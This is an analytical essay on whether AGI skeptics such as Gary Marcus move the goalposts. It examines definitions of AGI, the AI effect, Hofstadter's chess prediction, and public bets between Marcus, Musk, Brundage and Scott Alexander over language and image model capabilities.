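# Moving the goalposts on AGI: the charge against skeptics and the case for revising the criteria

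## What does it mean to move the goalposts on AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with abilities as broad and adaptable as a human's. The term became popular among computer scientists in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that these scientists were reacting to projects such as Deep Blue, an IBM computer that played chess superbly but could do nothing else. They wanted the field to return to its original aim of building a broadly capable machine.

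Today the argument over AGI is mostly about large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these networks to predict the next word in a text. To do this well, a network has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world, and the finished models can do many things that nobody directly trained them to do. As the models have improved, people who think AGI is here or close have accused skeptics of raising the requirements each time a machine meets them. The usual target is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, who answers that his opponents are the ones who changed the meaning of the term.

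### What counts as AGI

The AGI Society notes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. The proposed definitions also require different abilities. In OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at most work that has economic value. The “coffee test”, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. Software that did most office jobs better than people do might come close to meeting OpenAI's definition but would still fail the coffee test.

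*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, leaving out physical skill and economic effect. The paper, which Marcus co-wrote, opens by calling AGI “a constantly moving goalpost”. It tests ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, taken from a theory of human cognition that psychologists built on a century of test results. Each ability makes up a tenth of the score, and only 100% counts as AGI, so a system that was perfect at nine and scored zero on the tenth would fall short at 90%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Those figures are now several models out of date, but the uneven scores across abilities explain why two people can disagree so completely about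 how far along the same system is. This definition is by far the most precise of the three, but according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), it does not settle whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when a person prompts it.

People also disagree about whether "general" means "good". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats the two as separate dimensions in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He considers the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. By that standard, AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, a researcher who adopted the term early, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet to learn what it knows, a standard under which AGI has not arrived. Jensen Huang,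 the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not say which definition he had in mind when he announced in September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, that AGI was here.

Skeptics cite the absence of AGI as a reason to discount warnings of extreme risk. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term doesn't refer to any particular technology that is on the way. Opponents of the skeptics reply that if the standard for AGI always rises, its absence can't reassure anyone, because skeptics would say "not yet" however capable the machines became.

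### Four things people mean by the charge

Moving the goalposts means replacing a stated condition with a harder one after someone has met it, instead of conceding. It matters whether the original condition was sufficient or necessary. Meeting a sufficient condition guarantees that a system is AGI, while failing a necessary condition rules it out. Suppose a critic said in 2015 that no machine could be generally intelligent if it played the board game go badly, then asked for more a year later when a program beat the best human players. The critic has not gone back on the original claim, which made playing go well necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient.

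A person clearly moves the goalposts on AGI when they say a machine would be intelligent if it did some task, watch a machine do it, and then name another task. Some people, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, defend even this if the person admits the change and gives a reason. But people also use the phrase for at least three other things, and in none of them has anyone clearly done what the accuser alleges.

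Often the successive demands come from different people. In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, before losing the match. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report carried by The Spokesman-Review that month, includes the philosopher John Searle's reply that human intelligence requires consciousness. In the same report the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asks what “the new arbitrary measure” will be, and suggests go, or filling in a tax form without triggering an audit. After Deep Blue's later victory, the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord argued in The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* that the true test was creativity, such as writing fiction. Searle was not retreating, though these demands sound like a retreat when read in sequence. He had already written a book against the possibility of mechanical thought, and chess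 was never his condition. Skeptics as a group never agreed on a criterion, so it is hard to show that they abandoned one.

Sometimes critics drop a test because a machine passed it without having the ability that the test was supposed to reveal. People use such tests as proxies because general intelligence itself is harder to check. Mitchell makes this complaint about the bar exam and the SAT. Examiners assume that a person who does well on the bar exam can do much else that a lawyer does, which is usually true of people but may not be true of a model that has absorbed vast numbers of similar questions. The organisation ARC Prize is similarly cautious about its own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning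 between requests, and ARC Prize cautions that even a saturated score would not prove AGI. Such a caution deserves much more credit if it was given before the result, as a limit on what the test could show, because one given afterwards may be an excuse.

Finally, a forecast can fail. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus erred in the opposite direction. According to The Wilson Quarterly, he wrote in 1992 that formidable chess computers would remain science fiction. Such errors are good reasons to trust the forecaster less next time, but they are errors about what engineers will achieve, and a person can make them without having said that the feat would amount to intelligence.

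### The AI effect

The suspicion behind the charge is older than the term AGI. Decades ago, observers of the field noticed that people tend to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, a tendency now known as the AI effect. Its most quoted formulation is “AI is whatever hasn't been done yet”, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Tesler writes in *CV*, a page on his website, that what he actually said, in about 1970, was “Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet”.

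The correction shifts the point from which programs get called AI to human pride. Tesler argued that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must not be intelligence. The historian Pamela McCorduck was closer to the familiar version when she described an “odd paradox” in *Machines Who Think*. Other fields absorb the programs that work, and AI researchers keep only the problems they have not solved. On her account, the field can look like a perpetual failure even if nobody is defensive about human intelligence.

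The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave Wired magazine a different explanation in 2002, saying that once people understand how a system works, they tend to regard it as just computation. This can be a bias, since a full account of the brain might make human thought look like just computation too. But it can also be a fair inference if the explanation shows that a program gets its answers by a method that would be useless for anything else.

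People can easily see the AI effect where there is none. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, a 2024 blog post, describes a dinner with Aleks Jakulin, an academic researcher turned entrepreneur, who said that the new language models impressed him but were clearly not intelligent. This reminded the blogger of the old saying in the post's title. But Jakulin had changed his mind only if he had once held that such models would be intelligent.

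### Hofstadter and chess

About eighty pages after Tesler's remark, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* makes a prediction that became a standard example of the AI effect. Hofstadter wrote that programs might come along that could beat everyone at chess, but they would be “programs of general intelligence” rather than chess programs. They would be as temperamental as people, and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside the system one is working in and see it whole, and that a program with that ability would not stay confined to chess. He called these ideas speculations and said that his opinions might change as AI developed.

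The passage forecasts that no mere chess program would become unbeatable. It also comes close to treating the ability to beat everyone at chess as sufficient for general intelligence. Deep Blue undermined both ideas. Hofstadter had already abandoned the second by February 1996, when Deep Blue had won its first game against Kasparov but was still more than a year from winning a match. “I used to think chess required thought,” he told the Times. “Now, I realize it doesn't.” He said one could get around deep thinking in chess, much as one can fly without flapping wings. But he thought music and literature required a soul, and said that if a computer ever produced them at an artistic level, he would find it “a terrible thing”.

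This can easily be read as evasion. Hofstadter had named a feat, and when machines were about to achieve it, he said it had never required thought. The criterion he kept was the soul, which nobody knows how to test for. He also says he would find the next success terrible, which shows that he hopes it won't happen.

The other reading is that Hofstadter had learned something about chess. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, set out the evidence soon after the 1996 match. He wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. It could only produce the next move. By Hofstadter's old condition, this machine would have counted as generally intelligent, but hardly anyone wanted to call it that. Simon was willing to make the weaker claim that it was thinking.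 Kasparov told reporters in 1996 that he sensed the first signs of artificial intelligence in it. Years later, he wrote that after losing to it he had decided it was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is.

Davis went further and argued that Hofstadter had been right at a deeper level, because Kasparov won in 1996 by standing back from the game, finding Deep Blue's weaknesses and exploiting them, which the machine could not do. Davis added that his point would survive even if a later program overcame this ability within a chess match. A program did so in 1997, and although his point may have survived, the 1996 match was no longer evidence for it.

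I think Hofstadter's case falls between the plain fault and an honest correction, closer to the correction. He did drop one of his own conditions, as the charge requires, but he said so publicly before the decisive match. Music and literature were not new demands either, since his book had already grouped them with chess as creative arts, and he only removed chess from the list. His later remarks also count against pure evasion. In 1996 he said that Deep Blue's win had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent, but in an interview posted as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he names Kasparov's defeat among the "unreachable goals" that gave him pause when computers reached them.

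### An experiment on ordinary judgment

Anecdotes about famous people cannot show how common the tendency is. The psychologists Santoro and Monin tested for something like it at Stanford and published the results in 2023 as *The AI Effect* in the Journal of Experimental Social Psychology. They began with a list of twenty human attributes. Machines seemed to share ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humor, holding beliefs and feeling love. The 200 people surveyed rated humans as more capable than machines on all twenty, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

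In the main test, which Simmons (2023) describes in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, the researchers split about 800 people into two groups. One read an article about the AI revolution, and the other read about the remarkable qualities of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Further experiments tested whether this happened simply because participants were thinking of a non-human thing in human terms, or because they were guessing what the researchers wanted. In these experiments, merely mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the result. The five studies had 5,111 participants in total.

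Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would play down the attributes that machines share, but readers of the AI article rated logic and language just as essential as the other group did. This matters for the charge of moving the goalposts because the AI effect, as Tesler and McCorduck described it, means dropping an ability from the list once a machine has it. The participants dropped none and put more weight on what machines seemed to lack.

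The participants were also answering a question about what makes someone human, not what would make a machine intelligent. Someone can think love is essential to being human without requiring it of AGI. The experiments compared separate groups, so they did not track whether any one person stated a condition and later replaced it with a harder one. They ran in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and Santoro and Monin wonder whether regular users still feel threatened.

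These studies are still fairly good evidence that news of AI progress shifts lay people's attention toward whatever machines cannot yet do. Expert critics may well react the same way. Unlike the participants, though, an expert who publishes criteria with reasons and a date gives readers something to check. Even a critic with a defensive motive may be right that the old test was bad.

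## Have the critics changed the standard, or have their opponents?

The case against Marcus rests mainly on his published lists of questions that language models got wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander described the pattern in *My Bet*, a June 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten. Someone releases an impressive model. Somebody else, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require true intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then does them easily, and the objectors look for slightly harder ones.

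### Three lists of failures

Marcus published the first list of failed prompts in January 2020. It covered GPT-2, an OpenAI model that continued text a user gave it. For a prompt in which two trophies were on a table and another was added, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Alexander gave nine of these prompts, most of the list, to an improved version of GPT-3. GPT-3 got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. It answered three for the trophies and Greek for Mykonos, but when the prompt described the speaker leaving some keys in a pub and going home, it wrote that the keys were in the speaker's purse.

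By then Marcus had a second list, from 2020, when he and Ernest Davis tried about 150 examples on the original GPT-3 and wrote about the failures in MIT Technology Review. In one, a dining table was too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw. In another, someone asked where the clothes they had left at the dry cleaner's were, and GPT-3 answered, "I have a lot of clothes." In the same Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander reran six of the failures on the newer version and gave it four and a half out of six. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, later counted fifteen problems on this list and wrote that GPT-4 could solve most of them, though he gave no exact score.

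Todd's main complaint, in February 2025, was about a third list. Marcus had asked ChatGPT for a table of every US state with its population, area and median household income, and it left some states out. He also asked it to count the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. From the mistakes he concluded, in Todd's telling, that AGI was an example of "the madness of crowds". But Marcus had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Todd paid $20 a month for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and saw none of the same mistakes. His check was a bit casual. He used US states instead of the provinces because he was running out of patience, and he admitted that some of the figures were probably wrong.

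Even so, the complaint is fair. In 2020 Marcus had a good excuse for patchy testing, because OpenAI never gave him proper access to GPT-3 and he had to use a stranger's. By 2025 anyone could pay to use the better model, and a judgment about how close AGI is should start from the best system available.

None of this yet shows that Marcus moved the goalposts. In Alexander's summary, Marcus said that certain tasks require true intelligence, which would make any machine that does them truly intelligent, and then took that back. Marcus claims less in the passages that Alexander quotes. He treated GPT-2's failures as signs that it had no real understanding, and also as "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches". The retests showed that more of the same approach fixed most of the errors, so the errors were poor evidence that the approach had reached its limits.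 Whether GPT-2's failures showed a lack of real understanding remains open, as Alexander himself wrote on Astral Codex Ten. His example was ELIZA, an early chatbot that would greet a user again in the middle of a conversation. A programmer could fix that fault without giving ELIZA anything like human intelligence.

### What would count as understanding?

Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He accepted that newer models did better on the old questions, but argued that the questions only illustrated an underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world". He saw no reason to think that more text had solved it, and he still thought the models could not be trusted with physical, social or biological reasoning.

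He also passed on a statistical objection from Davis. Alexander had retested only the questions that the old model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not decline. This can make a model seem to improve when its answers merely vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of a hundred questions correctly. It will get about fifty wrong on the first attempt, and if a tester asks those fifty again, the same model will get about twenty-five right. When Davis checked the full set of Technology Review questions, he found a much more modest improvement, and some answers had got worse. Alexander's scores are therefore weaker evidence than they look, although Marcus agreed that the chance of a right answer had risen between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

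Marcus's reply is weak because he could give it however many questions a model answered correctly. Alexander pressed this objection in a second post on Astral Codex Ten, writing that each model solved more problems than the one before and that Marcus could not name any kind of reasoning problem that a GPT would never solve. Alexander also put the questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child is a small sample, but if failures like these prove that GPT-3 lacks a world model, they prove that the child lacks one too.

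Later in the same exchange, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus described a result that would show the underlying problem was gone. If a future GPT-10 was just like GPT-3 but bigger, and it could take in whole novels and films, answer subtle questions about the characters and tell people when to laugh, he would post a video admitting he was wrong. This is a real commitment, made in advance, but it tests whether size alone is enough, which was what the two men were arguing about. Developers have since added a good deal besides size, including the long reasoning that o1 does, so a system could understand films perfectly without obliging Marcus to admit he was wrong.

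Marcus's other answer was about how easily people can break a model. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4, and Alexander declined because he expected the same. Marcus added that finding a failure might take three paragraphs of prompting instead of one. If testers can try as hard as they like, no system could pass this test, and probably no person could either.

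The test would be much better if the two sides agreed on its terms beforehand. They could write new questions of the kinds Marcus listed, keep them unpublished, and give them to the best available model and a group of ordinary adults. If the model failed no more often than the adults in repeated batches, it would be hard to say what its supposed lack of understanding explained. If it did well on the published questions but badly on the new ones, Marcus would have been right.

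### A bet on five pictures

Alexander's own bet with a reader called Vitor had terms like these. It was about compositionality, which for an image model means giving each object the right attributes and putting it in the right place. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image model at the time, was bad at this. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought a real solution would need an internal model of the world.

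They bet $100 on five prompts. One described a library scene in stained glass, showing a woman with a raven perched on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. On 1 June 2025, the best image model would get ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three of the five prompts each produced a picture that was correct in every detail. If the two disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge.

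After three months Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, Google's Imagen had produced a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail and a farmer holding a red basketball. Imagen would not draw people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as "sort of an attempt" at a farmer. After readers protested, professional graders at the data-labelling company Surge AI accepted only the cat. They found that the bell looked more like a globe and that the basketball was closer to orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. In this case the optimist had relaxed the condition when a model came close to meeting it.

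The graders gave DALL-E 3 two out of five in January 2024. Late that year, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave Google's newer model four, while Alexander gave three to Imagen 3 pictures from about the same time. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o got all five right on 1 June 2025, each on the first try, and that Gwern agreed he had won.

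In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that image models had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander himself had found a failure with a more complicated prompt about the fox.

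Marcus is right that success on five prompts is not the same as a general ability, but models keep succeeding at his individual examples. One of his favorites is a horse riding an astronaut, which is hard because models have seen so many pictures of people on horses. In June 2025, Marcus reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 failed at it four times out of four. Ten months later, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. Marcus predicts that failures of composition will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, though "easy" still needs a definition.

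### Marcus's countercharge

Around the start of 2025, Marcus wrote in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that he had kept his goalposts in place while other people had moved theirs, and he described four ways of doing so. He said that AGI had long had a reasonably clear meaning: an intelligence as flexible, general, resourceful and reliable as a human's.

One way to change the standard is to define AGI by economic value, as OpenAI's charter does. Marcus objects that companies could automate every job one at a time, each with its own specialized program, and still have nothing general. This is a good criticism of the definition, but Marcus reverses the dates when he uses it as evidence of moved goalposts. To show what OpenAI used to mean by AGI, he quotes a phrase from February 2023, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", although OpenAI had published the charter in 2018. The charter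 had already departed from what researchers meant by the term.

Marcus also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI and Microsoft were considering defining AGI as $100 billion in profits, and he points out that the iPhone met that definition long ago. The definition is absurd as an account of intelligence, but it is weak evidence of what anyone at either company thought intelligence was. The two companies had made AGI a trigger in their contract, so they needed a condition that accountants could check.

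Marcus's third complaint is about people who declare that current systems already qualify as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig did this in October 2023, when they wrote that the leading language models could competently do pretty much any information task that a person can do in words. Marcus and Davis answered that the models could not reliably write a biography without making things up, or play grandmaster-level chess without illegal moves. That answer disputes the models' performance. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would have changed the standard only if one of them had once asked for more, and Marcus does not say that either had. Agüera y Arcas, at least, has been consistent since. He told Musser in September 2026 that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Neither the enthusiasts nor the skeptics ever agreed on a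 single criterion.

Finally, some people write essays about the consequences of AGI without defining it. Marcus's example is a blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Without a definition, there is no standard to change, and nobody can check whether the writer's predictions came true.

### The exchange in Nature

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues from philosophy, linguistics and computer science argued at greater length in Nature that AGI is already here. They also reject economic criteria, because speed and profit are at most products of intelligence. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, where the four work, they think people confuse general intelligence with perfection or with superintelligence. No human knows everything or can do every task, so they consider it unfair to demand this of a machine. They ask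 instead for strong performance across a range of fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning.

Chen and his colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, the kind the Turing test examines by having people guess whether they are chatting with a human. In a 2025 study, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans. The next level is expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his colleagues say that the leading models have reached the first two levels, and that hardly any human reaches the third.

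The critics' opponents answer most objections by comparing models with people, as the extracts and comments in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* show. When critics object that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. They answer the objection that models have no bodies by saying that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They accept that models need far more data than a child does, but argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. They answer the objection about goals by comparing models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. They also hold that a system has a world model if it can work out how things would go under other conditions. If so, a model that answers enough questions of that kind has what Marcus said in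 2022 was missing.

Philosophers commenting on Daily Nous were mostly unconvinced. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and his colleagues define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, yet call it anthropocentric bias to require a body. Their definition takes humans as the measure, so this looks like a change of standard within a single essay, although "almost" allows some exceptions. Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behavior alone, because a big enough look-up table could in principle give all the right answers, and nobody would call it intelligent. So it is reasonable to ask how a machine gets its answers. Eryk Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) traces the essay's reasoning to functionalism, the theory that a mind is defined by what it does rather than by what it is made of.

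Marcus replied in Nature with the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi and the behavioral scientist Valerio Capraro. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* is a longer version of their reply. They argue that Chen and his colleagues can claim success only by redefining AGI as good performance on benchmarks. Developers can train a model for a benchmark, and a high score is a poor guide to how the model will handle something new. They also argue that very different processes can produce the same output. In one study, language models often rated the reliability of news sources much as people did, but when the evidence was thin, the models gave confident verdicts while people tended to hold back.

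Quattrociocchi and his co-authors are only partly right about redefinition. The older definition they cite, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007, measures an agent by how well it achieves goals across a wide range of environments. This supports them on robustness, since a model that falters when conditions change slightly does not meet it. But the definition doesn't require any particular process inside the agent. If they mean that AGI must also reach its answers in a suitable way, they have added a condition. If they mean only that the wrong kind of process will eventually produce failures, they are keeping to the older definition, and the dispute is about how often models fail in unfamiliar situations. People can measure that, and they need to do it again for each new model, because the reply describes the systems of early 2026.

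Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Citing it fits poorly with their complaint about economic definitions. The estimate is also a forecast of how much businesses will use AI, which depends on much more than how intelligent the systems are.

### “Welcome to the AGI era”

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company said the model likely marked the onset of AGI, and links this to the charter's definition. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was vaguer at the press briefing. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual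 concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

This example supports Marcus better than most of those on his own list, because it involves one organization and a condition it had published. The charter's condition is that a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work. That is hard to measure, but a system could be shown not to meet it, which would be impossible if AGI were a spiritual concept. OpenAI's change is closer to using the word "AGI" without the condition than to adopting an easier one.

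Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age he would eat his hat if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Marcus offered a similar bet on GPT-4 in 2022, but his had no human standard of comparison.

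## Has Gary Marcus kept to the criteria he stated?

Marcus put his criteria in writing on 31 May 2022, the day after Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. In an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he offered Musk a $100,000 bet and defined AGI as an intelligence about as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a human's, or more so. A week later he added that Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who helped popularize the term AGI, was happy with the definition. Marcus has since dated the definition to 2023, which makes his record look a year shorter than it is.

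Nobody could settle a bet with a definition like that, so Marcus adapted five tasks from a list he had just written with Ernest Davis. He predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to do the following:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what motivates them
- read a novel and reliably answer the same kinds of questions, going beyond the literal text
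- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking with a non-expert
- take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five. Marcus wrote that if it could do only one or two, nobody could say that the "general" part of AGI had been achieved. Three days later, he and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa, who had matched his stake, repeated in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) that AI "would have to clear" at least three before anyone could call it AGI.

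Both versions make completing three tasks necessary for AGI, but neither makes it sufficient. Marcus nonetheless offered to pay Musk, who never replied, if a machine completed three. He could therefore have lost the money and still denied that the winning machine was AGI. That would have looked bad, because he had offered the tasks as a way to make the term practical.

### What changed between 2022 and 2024

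In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stake to $10 million (Marcus, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*). Musk did not take this bet either. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts for that year, grades Musk's guess as mostly false, but notes that it is hard to judge because AI's abilities are uneven.

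This second challenge went beyond AGI as Marcus defined it. A machine could have roughly human flexibility and reliability without writing as well as the best living novelist, though one smarter than any single human presumably should write that well.

In June 2024 Marcus added a rule to the 2022 letter that a single system must do the three tasks, because “three separate systems would obviously not count as general”. He put the new words in italics and dated them. The rule makes the test harder, since Musk could have won under the original with separate programs for films, proofs and code. But it fits the definition, which was always about one flexible intelligence. When Marcus added the rule, no collection of systems had done three of the tasks.

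The next list came from a bet that was accepted, by Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, lists the ten tasks he and Marcus agreed on. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. Each has promised to donate his full sum even if he wins, so the result mainly determines who chooses the charity.

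The ten tasks came from two of Marcus's earlier lists, one about AGI and the other about intelligence on a par with leading humans. This table compares the bet with the 2022 offer.

| Term | 2022 offer | 2024 bet | Effect on AI's chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks needed | Three of five | Eight of ten | Harder |
| Deadline | 2029 | End of 2027 | Harder |
| Separate systems | No rule until June 2024, then a single system | Some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems | Harder in June 2024, then partly relaxed |
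| Film | Say accurately what is going on | Also follow plot twists, know when to laugh, summarize without spoilers and invent nothing | Harder |
| Novel | Any novel | New mainstream novels, without reading reviews | Harder to pass from memory, but fewer difficult books |
| Cooking | Any kitchen | Dropped | Easier |
| Code | More than 10,000 bug-free lines | The same | None |
| Proofs | Arbitrary proofs | Twenty papers that rely on mathematics already in formal libraries, all twenty correct | Easier |
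| Prize-level work | None | Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays, Nobel-caliber discoveries | Much harder |
| Other new tasks | None | Biographies and obituaries, legal briefs, unfamiliar video games | More ways to score, but more to get right |

Marcus and Brundage dropped cooking because they did not want the result to depend on advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They narrowed the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it with Davis. Under a later amendment, the biographies and obituaries should match those in the New York Times in length and quality.

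The prize-level tasks matter most, because a system that did only the other seven would fall one short of eight. The two men count four of the ten tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as needing expert ability, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient people. A system that could do only what ordinary adults and experts can do would score six.

One reader commented under the bet that the prize-level tasks were close to superintelligence and that the terms probably favored Marcus. The tasks are indeed too hard for a test of AGI, because Marcus's definition requires abilities comparable to human intelligence, and hardly any human could win one of these prizes.

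Marcus and Brundage agreed that doing eight of the tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality, which comes close to making it a sufficient condition for AGI, but they did not make it a necessary one. Brundage could therefore lose the bet at the end of 2027 because the best system did only seven tasks, even though that system might well be AGI by the 2022 definition.

The agreement also limits what Marcus can say if he loses. In a 2026 reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Marcus and their colleagues complain that people confuse performance on individual tasks with intelligence as a whole. But Marcus signed a statement that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence, so he could not easily dismiss it on those grounds.

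Marcus has therefore kept his definition but changed his list. These changes don't amount to moving the goalposts, because no machine had met the 2022 condition when he made them, and he published each one. His use of the new list is open to criticism, however. After OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke in September 2026 of an AGI era, Marcus answered with the ten tasks, three of which require more than his own definition does. The five tasks from 2022 would have been a fairer test of Brockman's claim.

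### Are the tasks still unsolved?

On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved “still looks to be approximately zero”. The next day, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he said that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded on any of them, and that it would be great to see whether OpenAI's new model could make progress. Neither post goes through the tasks one by one.

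His count is also stricter than the bet's terms. A panel of judges that does not include Marcus will decide the result. They are supposed to ask whether a task is feasible at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, and should not mark a task as failed merely because nobody has tried it. When Marcus says that no AI has succeeded, he seems to be counting only tasks that an AI has been shown to do.

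**Proofs.** This is probably the task closest to being completed. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reports that about 45% of them came with code that a computer can check. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the communities behind the proof checker Lean and its main library, Mathlib, have verified the proof.

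Those were new proofs, whereas the task is to translate papers from the existing literature, where authors often leave out steps they consider obvious. AI systems can clearly do this for a great deal of mathematics. The remaining dispute is about "arbitrary", which the amended bet turns into twenty out of twenty, a severe standard. If failures were independent, a system that got 90% of papers right would have only a 12% chance of getting twenty in a row, and even odds would require a success rate of nearly 97%. Retries would help a lot, since Lean rejects a faulty proof immediately. But people would still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the one in the paper, because Lean can't.

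**Code.** In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The program is over fifty times the length Marcus asked for. But Claude had the old program as an exact specification, and the bet requires working from a description in ordinary language or a conversation with a non-expert.

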